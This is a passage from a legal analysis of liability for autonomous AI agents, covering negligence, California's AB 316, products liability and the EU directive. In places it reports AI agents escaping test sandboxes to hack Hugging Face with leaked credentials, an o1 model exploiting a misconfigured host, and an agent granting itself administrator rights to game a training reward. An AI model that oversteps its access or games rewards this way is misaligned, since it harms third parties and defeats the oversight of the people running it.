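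Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) warns that companies may break hacking laws by taking defensive measures outside their own systems. Suppose a company hacked by an AI model retaliates by wiping the server the attack came from, and the server belongs to an innocent bystander. If the bystander sues the AI developer, the developer could reasonably argue that the retaliation was extraordinary and that the hacked company should pay.

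Someone else's crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory working with anthrax owes the public a duty to guard against theft, even though a thief would have to choose to use the anthrax. It's hard to see why an agent's choice should excuse the company that was testing it if a murderer's free choice doesn't excuse the laboratory.

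The developer would also struggle to describe its own model as a third party. It might do better to call the model a force. Alexi's *What is the test for a superseding cause?* quotes *Slothower v. Inalliance* (2014), a California appeal, which says that a superseding cause can be a third party's act "or other force". That covers floods, and perhaps AI agents too. However, a superseding cause has to intervene, and this agent was already running when the developer relied on the weak sandbox. A superseding cause also usually leaves the victim with somebody else to blame, whereas here responsibility would pass to the model, which owns nothing and can't be sued.

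The law on animals, children and employees mostly supports this conclusion. A horse that walks through a broken fence onto a road has made a choice of sorts, but its owner can still be liable for not mending the fence. In *Ellis v. D'Angelo* (1953), a four-year-old attacked a babysitter and broke bones in her arms. A California appeals court let her sue the parents for failing to warn her that the boy had a habit of attacking people. The court also thought a child of four could commit battery but was too young to be negligent, so the boy's intent did not protect his parents. A company that carelessly supervises an employee can be liable for what he chooses to do, separately from its automatic liability as an employer. Ramakrishnan points out that courts in such cases look at matters like training and don't need to explain what went on in the employee's brain.

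The developer can fairly reply that the parents knew about this particular child, whereas the developer may have had no idea what its new model would do. But a developer trains its model, while parents don't choose their child's character.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to an agent who works for somebody and creates risks but has no intentions of his own. They would therefore have the law judge the people behind the program by objective standards, such as reasonable care in designing, training and using it, instead of arguing about what the model chose. They add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

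This describes negligence law fairly well, but where a law requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask only whether the people responsible for the AI had acted reasonably. They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind largely to protect human freedom, because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may stop doing useful things, and that a program has no freedom to protect. But the engineers who build it do, and under the hacking statutes the proposal could make their careless mistake a crime.

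Ramakrishnan disagrees that models lack intentions, arguing that an agent has an intention in the sense that matters if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay would use a list of factors to decide whether to treat an AI's act as intentional for each legal purpose. The disagreement matters a good deal for intentional torts but very little for negligence, because a developer has to contain a hacking agent whether or not the agent has intentions. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) rejects the idea that an AI system is an independent agent with no principal behind it.

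### What California's statute forbids

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Because the statute covers those who used the AI, it applies to the photographer's accountant as well as to the developer.

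The legislature was closing off a defence that defendants had rarely raised. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had won with that defence. Its example of a failed attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

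Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes a September amendment clarifying that the defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence of other people's comparative fault. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, including breach.

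| What the developer argues | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent did this by itself, so the company is not responsible | No |
| The agent would have got out of a better sandbox too | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| No reasonable company would have expected this | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The victim was still using a leaked password | Yes, as comparative fault |
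| The company tested the model with reasonable care | Yes, because the claimant has to prove breach |

The first and third arguments are easy to confuse. A developer's lawyer can still tell the jury that the agent surprised everyone, as long as the lawyer is arguing about what the company should have expected. A judge will probably have to explain the difference to jurors, and some of them won't see it. The statute should also bar developers from arguing that the model itself was a superseding cause, since that is the barred defence in different words. A developer could still argue that a human who intervened was the superseding cause.

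Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that it would not make cases any easier to prove. The Initiative's description seems more accurate.

### How precisely must the developer have foreseen the harm?

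OpenAI could describe the Hugging Face break-in in so much detail that nobody would have predicted those exact events, while a claimant will describe it more generally, as a hacking agent breaking into someone's systems.

Courts usually prefer a description closer to the claimant's. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews how American courts use foreseeability at each stage of a negligence case. On breach, it borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they created the same dangers. On legal cause, the injury generally has to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", though a strange sequence of events need not defeat the claim. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened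 a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court still found her death foreseeable.

The victim's identity can matter more. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard knocked a package from a passenger's arms, and the fireworks inside it exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to someone standing where she was. Hugging Face could answer that an escaped agent can reach any computer connected to the internet, however far away. Its claim doesn't require OpenAI to have foreseen harm to Hugging Face in particular, although a company that hosts datasets is a fairly obvious place to look for test answers.

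Weil and Herbosch both think it should be enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Abungu goes further and argues that developers are responsible for the unpredictability itself, because they choose methods that produce capable but opaque models and let a model find its own way to a goal instead of programming each step. Abungu therefore thinks judges deciding whether a duty exists should accept that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, without examining each accident in detail. Juries would still consider the details when deciding breach and legal cause.

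The argument is weaker where Abungu suggests that developers could use simpler, more transparent models, such as decision trees, because no decision tree could do what these agents do. The argument about training is stronger, since OpenAI chose to train its research model to persist at long tasks and should have expected it to do so. But the proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face, and California judges already decide duty by looking at categories of conduct.

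By mid-2026, developers had plenty of evidence that models cheat on tests. In its September 2024 safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI described a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the machine running the test, and used it to get the answer. In the May 2026 paper on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 often took an unintended route. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, listed a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight among the dangers that developers had to consider. Abungu warned in an article published three months before the break-in that agents "may intentionally override or misinterpret guardrails".

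OpenAI could answer that the o1 model never left the testing infrastructure and harmed no third party. That difference is real and might have persuaded a jury in 2024, but it is less persuasive for July 2026, when the models were much better at hacking and some had already reached the internet from OpenAI's sandboxes. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences.

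A developer could also hurt its own case by arguing that its model was impossible to predict. Weil argues that negligence law provides no remedy when no known precaution would have prevented the behaviour. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, and cites an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. In that case, Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". A developer that says it released a dangerous model it couldn't control might also have to pay punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued unpredictability in defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI has in the Raine case.

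### Who else has to pay?

A careless developer isn't excused because somebody else was careless too. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* makes this clear, and under the state's comparative fault rules the jury then gives each responsible party a percentage. Several others might get a share:

- **The maker of the flawed software.** All software has flaws, so the developer would need to show something worse, such as that the maker had ignored reports of this one. If the maker is liable for a defective product instead, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* confirms that a court can divide responsibility between a careless party and a strictly liable one.
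- **People who left credentials exposed.** An agent may use a stranger's leaked password to attack someone else. The stranger was perhaps careless, but it's doubtful whether he owed the eventual victim any duty.
- **The victim.** The standard is what a sensible business of that kind would do, not what would have stopped the best hacking model in the world. Using a password years after it leaked probably falls short. Having a flaw that nobody knew about doesn't.
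- **An outside evaluator.** If a testing firm was supposed to disconnect the internet and didn't, its share could be larger than the developer's. Their contract may say which of them ultimately pays.
- **A user.** The photographer's accountant might get a share for letting an agent delete files without checking its work.

The agent can't be assigned a share of the fault, even though section 1714.46 preserves evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity" and a developer might argue that its agent is an entity. The agent owes nobody a duty, so it has no legal fault to compare, and giving it a percentage would bring back the defence that the section forbids.

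Suppose an escaped agent destroys a company's data, causing a $1 million loss. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer, 10% to the maker of the flawed software and 20% to the company. The company cannot recover its own 20%, so the other two must pay the remaining $800,000.

How the defendants split the loss depends on the kind of damages. Under section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, which voters approved in 1986, each defendant pays only its own share of *non-economic* damages, such as pain and suffering. For *economic* damages, meaning measurable losses such as repair costs and lost business, California keeps the older rule of joint liability, so the victim can collect the whole $800,000 from either defendant, and the one that pays can try to recover the other's share. The table assumes the whole loss is economic.

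| What happens | Developer pays | Software maker pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defendants can pay | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| The software maker is bankrupt | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| The developer is bankrupt | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| The software maker settles early for $50,000 | $750,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The result in the third row seems harsh on a software maker that was only 10% at fault, but it gives the victim of a small, uninsured developer a good reason to sue a large software company as well. In the last row, the developer can't claim the other $50,000 because a judge has approved the settlement as made in good faith. If the whole $1 million were instead for a hospital patient's pain and suffering, the developer's bankruptcy would leave the patient with only $100,000.

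The victim may not be able to recover every financial loss as "economic damages," because the economic loss rule applies first. If $300,000 of the million was staff time that the judge won't treat as a result of property damage, the jury's percentages apply only to the other $700,000. The developer's share falls to $490,000 and the software maker's to $70,000, and the victim bears the remaining $440,000.

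## When does products liability apply to a model that acts on its own?

Under products liability, a claimant could avoid much of the argument about alerts, restarts and what OpenAI's staff believed, because the jury would be judging a product instead of the people who made it. But the claimant would first have to show that the model is a product and that the developer supplied it to customers. The claimant would then have to prove a defect, and the usual tests for defective design involve much of the same weighing of risks and costs as negligence.

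### Products, services and software

Strict liability covers products but not services. The Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and includes other things if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to such property. Courts exempted services mainly to protect people such as doctors, accountants and architects, who sell their judgment and should not be liable for every bad result.

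In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey (2024) quotes a California court that called a product "a physical article" and a service "no more than direct human action or human performance". An AI agent fits neither description, because it has no physical form and no human performs its tasks, such as booking a class or tidying a folder.

Courts are also reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat, and a federal appeals court held that they could not bring a products claim against the publisher. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court reasoned that a pilot uses a chart directly, like a tool, whereas the book was "pure thought and expression". Sharkey notes that someone has since been hospitalized because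 an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and doubts that products liability should depend on whether the system's output was more like a chart or a book. It is easier to apply products liability to a hacking agent than to a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the agent can cause harm without anyone reading or believing its output.

US courts disagree about whether apps and websites are products. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms are not products, though she let the negligence claims continue. One of her reasons was that products liability assumes "a product is a static thing", while each user of a platform sees something different. A federal judge in California, handling similar lawsuits, considered each disputed feature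 separately and asked whether it was more like a physical object or an idea. She held that some of the features could support a products liability claim.

In a tentative ruling, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge did not decide whether Uber's app was a product. The claimants had alleged that it was, which was enough to get past a demurrer, and they could try to prove it later. The judge also pointed out that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value". Judge Kuhl's ruling therefore doesn't bind other California judges, but a developer would still cite it, because an agent's behaviour varies between users at least as much as a social media feed does.

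Sharkey would ask whether software resembles mass-produced goods that expose many people to danger, rather than whether it is tangible. On this view, off-the-shelf models such as ChatGPT and Claude are products because every customer starts with the same one. An agent trained on a particular law firm's files to imitate its work might be a service. Under this approach, the agent that the photographer's accountant used would be a product, which seems right. The risk of widespread harm is less useful as a test, though, because services such as air travel can also harm many people.

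The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that software has mostly escaped tort liability for other reasons: the harm usually doesn't happen in the physical world, and customers accept contracts in which the developer disclaims responsibility. Those contracts matter less when an agent harms a stranger. The photographer never agreed to the developer's terms of service, so the developer can't rely on them.

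### What *Garcia* decided

A federal trial court in Florida issued the first major ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

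She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Garcia had also complained about what the characters wrote, and the ruling doesn't make those words a product. The design and the words are hard to separate, because the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations would not have been possible without the alleged design defects.

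The ruling is narrower than some descriptions of it suggest. The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true, and nobody had yet proved a defect. She applied Florida law, and her ruling binds no other court. She also said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, so the company could have raised its free speech argument again later. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give claimants false hope.

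In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no appeals court will review the ruling. The companies did not disclose the terms.

*Garcia* may be more useful to the victim of an AI agent that hacks than it was to chatbot users. Breaking into a server is neither an idea nor an expression, so the victim would not have to separate an app's features from its conversation. The victim could base a claim on the tools the agent had, or on what it could do without asking its user. A claim about the model's own tendency to hack would be harder, because no engineer added that tendency as a feature.

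### The chatbot suits against OpenAI

A San Francisco court may answer this question more fully. The Raine family, whose allegation about compressed safety testing is discussed above, sued OpenAI there in August 2025. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family argues that OpenAI is strictly liable because ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

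The cases began in several counties, including Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the claimants. They are now coordinated for pretrial proceedings in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats this as a sign that lawsuits over AI have become large-scale products litigation. The number of cases has grown, but coordination means only that they raise common questions. It doesn't show whether the claims are strong.

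On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the others. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. In the other two, the claimants say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

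If a judge in these cases decides whether ChatGPT is a product, the losing side will have a strong reason to appeal, and California might finally get a precedent. That precedent might not fully settle the question for autonomous agents. A court could hold that ChatGPT isn't a product because the alleged harm came from its words, which would leave open whether an agent that deletes files is a product.

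### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Developers couldn't use their contracts to waive this liability. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so it could help some people whose claims the economic loss rule bars.

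The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in early January 2027. Even if it passes, classifying AI systems as products would not end every dispute about carelessness, because the bill's claim for careless design is close to ordinary negligence.

### Must the developer have sold the model?

A stranger harmed by a product does not need to have bought it to bring a products liability claim. In *Elmore*, the bystander case described earlier, part of a nearly new car's drive shaft apparently came loose and the car swerved into an oncoming one. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car bring a strict liability claim against the manufacturer and the dealer. Similarly, the company whose booking system an agent hacked could sue the agent's developer, even though only the man who wanted a place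 in the fitness class was a customer.

Products liability can probably apply even though customers never receive a copy of the model. They pay to use it on the developer's computers, which is like renting it. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), a mechanic was hurt when a ladder broke on a fuel truck that Shell had leased to his employer. The California Supreme Court held that strict liability applies to companies that lease goods as well as those that sell them.

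But products liability applies only if somebody outside the company received the product in some commercial way. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion does not meet this condition, because only a few OpenAI staff used it. Ramakrishnan points out that the condition excludes much more than escapes. Suppose a thief steals a badly protected model and uses it to kill people. Or suppose a developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message boards, and the model encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. The developer has not sold or distributed the model in either case, so products liability does not apply, but negligence law covers both.

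The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear because it was already on sale. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had put the model on the market and that its tendency to attack outside systems is a defect wherever it runs. OpenAI would reply that the copies involved had never left the company and ran without safeguards that come with the commercial version. Suppose a carmaker takes a car of a model it sells, removes the brakes for an experiment, and the car rolls off the test track into a pedestrian. The pedestrian has an excellent negligence claim, but it would be odd to say that the carmaker had sold that particular car.

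OpenAI probably has the better argument. Even if Hugging Face won this argument, it wouldn't gain much, because GPT-5.6 Sol did much less of the damage than the research model. Hugging Face would have to separate the costs caused by each model.

Giving a model to a trusted outsider to measure its abilities is also not commercial distribution, according to Ramakrishnan. This would exclude most products liability claims over the models that AISI and Irregular were testing, even models that the public could buy in another form. A free trial for potential customers does count, because the Restatement treats giving away products to promote their use as commercial distribution.

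Courts could in principle extend products liability to internal use. Ramakrishnan objects that this would have awkward side effects, because the law makes everyone in a product's chain of distribution liable. If products liability covered a developer's noncommercial release of a model, a hobbyist who put the model into a free app might also have to pay for its defects. That is a good reason for caution about free releases, but a weaker one for exempting a company's internal use, which involves no hobbyist. The stronger objection is that a judge who wants to help Hugging Face doesn't need to read "sells" so broadly, because negligence already applies.

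Even when a model is sold, it can be hard to decide what counts as part of the product. Suppose the booking agent's developer uses a second model to watch for hacking by all its customer-facing models, and the second model misses the break-in. If the monitor is a component of the agent, its failure may be a defect in the product. If it is a separate internal system that never communicates with the agents it watches, Ramakrishnan thinks it would be strained to say the developer had sold it. Whether the hacked company has a products claim would then depend on how engineers had connected the two models.

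### Sharkey's case for the products approach

Sharkey favours products liability because it concentrates on what is wrong with the product rather than on how the developer works, which outsiders usually can't see. Products liability has also adapted to new technology before. Partly because of cars, New York's highest court decided in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) to let people sue a manufacturer they had no contract with, and mass production later led to strict liability. Sharkey thinks AI is the next step, and would combine products liability with government review of models before release, as happens with medicines.

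Sharkey also argues that lawsuits bring out information. Drug trials do not reveal every side effect, and the prospect of liability gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking once millions of people are taking the drug. Ramakrishnan worries that liability will make AI developers look less hard for problems. Sharkey's drug example partly answers this worry, but it depends on a regulator that requires drug companies to test.

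Products liability also covers companies that supply components. The man in Australia might have been using a small company's booking app that ran on a frontier developer's model. Sharkey argues that the frontier developer could still be liable if its model was a defective component, which would matter a lot if the small company had no money. The frontier developer would try to show that the fault was in the tools and instructions the small company had added.

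Ramakrishnan objects that calling a model a product directs jurors' attention to the wrong thing. A training process finds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by trial and error, so developers don't design them directly. If the developer's mistake was testing too little or failing to monitor the model, asking jurors about "an alternative design" addresses it only indirectly. Sharkey has replied elsewhere that a claimant can cite testing and other development choices in a products case too.

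Sharkey has the stronger argument for a model on sale, because the claimant can at least examine the product and often knows very little about the process. The approach offers much less when the model is still being tested. Sharkey explains that products liability applies after release to encourage companies to test beforehand, but here the testing caused the harm.

### Deciding whether a design is defective

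California has two tests for a defective design, both from the state supreme court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a construction site when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers to stabilise it, among other safety features.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this test to cases in which jurors know from everyday experience what to expect. They don't need an expert to know that a car shouldn't explode while stopped at a traffic light, but they may have no sensible expectation of how its frame should bend in a particular collision.

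Under the risk-utility test, jurors decide whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Claimants in California have a large advantage because once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. The court in *Barker* reasoned that manufacturers have most of the evidence about what other designs would have cost. According to the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

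Many other states are less generous to claimants. Some require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, as the 1998 Restatement recommends, and to show that it would have made the product safer. Sharkey says few courts have adopted a test this strict, though most weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form.

| Test | Who must prove what | An agent on sale that hacks a booking system | A model that escapes from a hacking test |
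|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The claimant: the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | Fairly promising, if the judge thinks jurors can apply it | Poor, because the model has no ordinary consumers |
| California's risk-utility test | The claimant: the design caused the harm. The developer: its benefits outweighed its risks | Probably the best test for the claimant | Weak, because the test needed a model that could hack |
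| Reasonable alternative design | The claimant: a safer design was practical | Possible, with an expert | Possible for instructions to stay within bounds, but not for filters that block hacking |

### An agent on sale that hacks a booking system

The consumer-expectations test looks simple to apply here. People who ask an assistant for a place in a class expect it to join the waiting list or tell them the class is full. They don't expect it to commit a computer crime in their name, and a jury can understand that without an engineer's testimony.

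The developer would ask whose expectations count. Ramakrishnan cites a suit against fertiliser makers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. It failed partly because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe "than would be expected by a farmer". The man in Australia, like the farmer, got what he wanted from the product while other people were harmed. But farmers know that fertiliser can explode, and most people buying an agent would be alarmed to learn that it might hack a gym. So the company that runs the booking system should have a reasonable chance under this test.

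Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff could argue that the agent should have had a second model to review risky actions. Suppose the review costs one cent per task and prevents 80% of break-ins, and each break-in causes $50,000 of harm that the law will compensate. If the agent would break into something once in a million tasks without the review, the expected harm is five cents per task. The review would prevent four cents of that harm for one cent, so leaving it out is hard to justify. The review would cost more than the harm it prevents only if break-ins were rarer than about one in four million tasks.

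It may be that nobody knows whether the true rate is above or below one in four million. In California, where the developer has to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks, that uncertainty hurts the developer, but it hurts the booking company in a state where the claimant must prove that the alternative was reasonable. A claimant who can't identify a specific flaw might try the malfunction rule instead. In California, a later update that fixed the problem may also be admissible.

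The claimant could also complain about the training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to save a social media post with a particular update time during training, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser had full control of the machine. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a reward. An agent that learns from such examples might well treat a full class as another obstacle to get around. The developer would answer, as OpenAI does, that people often want an agent to find shortcuts, so training can't punish all of them.

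Pleading both negligence and products liability carries a risk. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a jury found that a Chevrolet Blazer's design was not defective but that General Motors had designed it negligently, and a California appeals court held that the two findings were inconsistent. A claimant who fails to prove that an agent's design was defective may therefore also lose a negligence claim based on the same design. A claim that staff ignored an alert is safer because it doesn't depend on the design.

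Even a successful claimant may recover little, because products liability, like negligence, mostly excludes purely financial loss. The company could claim if the agent corrupted its booking records, but the customer who lost a place would probably get nothing.

### OpenAI's 100-fold reduction

OpenAI has published evidence that a safer design exists. The instructions and software that Codex uses in production could cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside a hacking exercise more than 100-fold, and OpenAI found a similar drop with those used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on some of the runs involved in the break-in and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

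This is very good evidence for a claimant who has to propose an alternative design. OpenAI already sells products with these protections, so it can hardly call them impractical or too expensive. The figure would be most useful against a company that sells an agent without similar protections, perhaps because it pays for access to the underlying model and writes its own instructions.

But in a claim over ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI could cite the 100-fold reduction in its own defence, because the product it sells already includes the safer design. A reduction of that size can still leave many accidents. If an unprotected agent would break into something once in 10,000 tasks, the protected version would do so once in a million. At ten million tasks a day, that is ten break-ins a day, and each victim would have to argue for an even safer design. A claimant might point to the automatic reviewer,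 which OpenAI recommends to Codex customers, and ask why it wasn't compulsory. The figure also comes from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hack, so the reduction could be larger or smaller on ordinary tasks.

The figure is weaker evidence of a defect when the model is under test. Filters that block hacking would defeat the purpose of the test, so they are not a reasonable alternative design. A claimant should therefore concentrate on the standing instructions, which OpenAI could probably have kept without spoiling the measurement.

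Even so, the figure fits better in a negligence case. If OpenAI wanted to test its models without any protections, it could still have used a better sandbox. A sandbox is not part of the model's design, so a jury that looked only for a defect in the model could miss the most important mistake.

### What could a warning do for a stranger?

A warning to customers doesn't reach the stranger whose system an agent hacks, so it could protect the stranger only by changing what the customer does. If the accountant had known that the agent sometimes deletes files to make room, the accountant might have copied the photographer's archive first. The photographer would have to show that the developer failed to warn about this and that the accountant would have heeded a warning. Ramakrishnan notes that some courts make this easier by presuming that people follow warnings, though that presumption may be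 optimistic for software users.

In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the danger. A parent has strong reason to act on such a warning, but the man who wanted a place in the class had less, because the danger was to other people. Under the Restatement, a warning also doesn't substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a developer can't make a hacking agent acceptable by mentioning the problem in its terms of service.

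Sharkey emphasises that the duty to warn can continue after a sale. The Restatement requires a warning if the seller learns of a substantial risk, can identify the people to warn and reach them effectively, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. A developer that discovers its agent has been breaking into a particular brand of booking software could easily warn the software's maker, but it could not usefully warn everyone with a computer connected to the internet.

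OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. That defence depends on a human user's plans being secret. When the attacker is a developer's own agent, the developer has the agent's logs and may be the only company able to detect the attack in advance.

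For the same reason, a warning could have helped Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed in May that its agents were using leaked credentials on Hugging Face's website and had said so, Hugging Face could have cancelled those credentials and looked for other leaked ones. But the agents were doing research inside OpenAI and no product had reached a customer, so a claim over the missing warning would have to be for negligence.

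## What does the European Union's new product liability law change?

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer must pay for damage that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. US courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's 27 member states must write the directive's rules into their own laws by December 9, 2026.

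The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Products released earlier stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. (The original date was December 9, which left products released that day under neither law, so the EU corrected it in May.) A model already on sale would come under the new rules only if its developer substantially modified it, but developers replace their models so often that this exception won't matter for long.

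### What counts as a product, and as a defect

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, according to its recitals, which explain the rules and help judges interpret them. An agent that runs only on its developer's servers therefore qualifies. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's bad advice could raise much the same argument as the mushroom encyclopedia did in the US. When an agent deletes files, however, the damage comes from running the software.

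Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This resembles California's consumer-expectations test, but the Directive also lists circumstances that the court must consider, including the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody expected its agent's behaviour.

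The court must also consider cybersecurity. This mainly concerns products that are easy to break into, rather than products that attack other systems, so it would help someone whose agent was hijacked by a criminal. The developer would have to pay in full for harm caused by a defect that let the hijacker in, even though the hijacker was also to blame.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release. A developer that hosts its own model will seldom be able to use this defense, because a manufacturer that can still update its software keeps control of it and is liable for defects its updates introduce. The manufacturer is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. A developer cannot avoid liability by publishing a long list of ways its model might misbehave.

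### Getting evidence out of the developer

Claimants in many European countries have had much less access to the other side's documents than Americans have. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

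The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may involve compiling new documents. A consumer facing millions of lines of agent logs could find a readable summary more useful than the logs. The law firm Reed Smith warns its clients in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that many member states don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A developer might therefore have to give a European claimant its in-house lawyers' investigation, which it could withhold from a Californian one.

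The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive allows several presumptions:

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer won't hand over the agent's logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The agent keeps no logs, although the law requires them |
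| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use causes the damage | A defect | A user asks the agent to sort a folder, and it empties the folder |
| The claimant proves a defect, and the damage is typical of it | Causation | The agent has a proven habit of deleting files, and files have disappeared |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model acted as it did |

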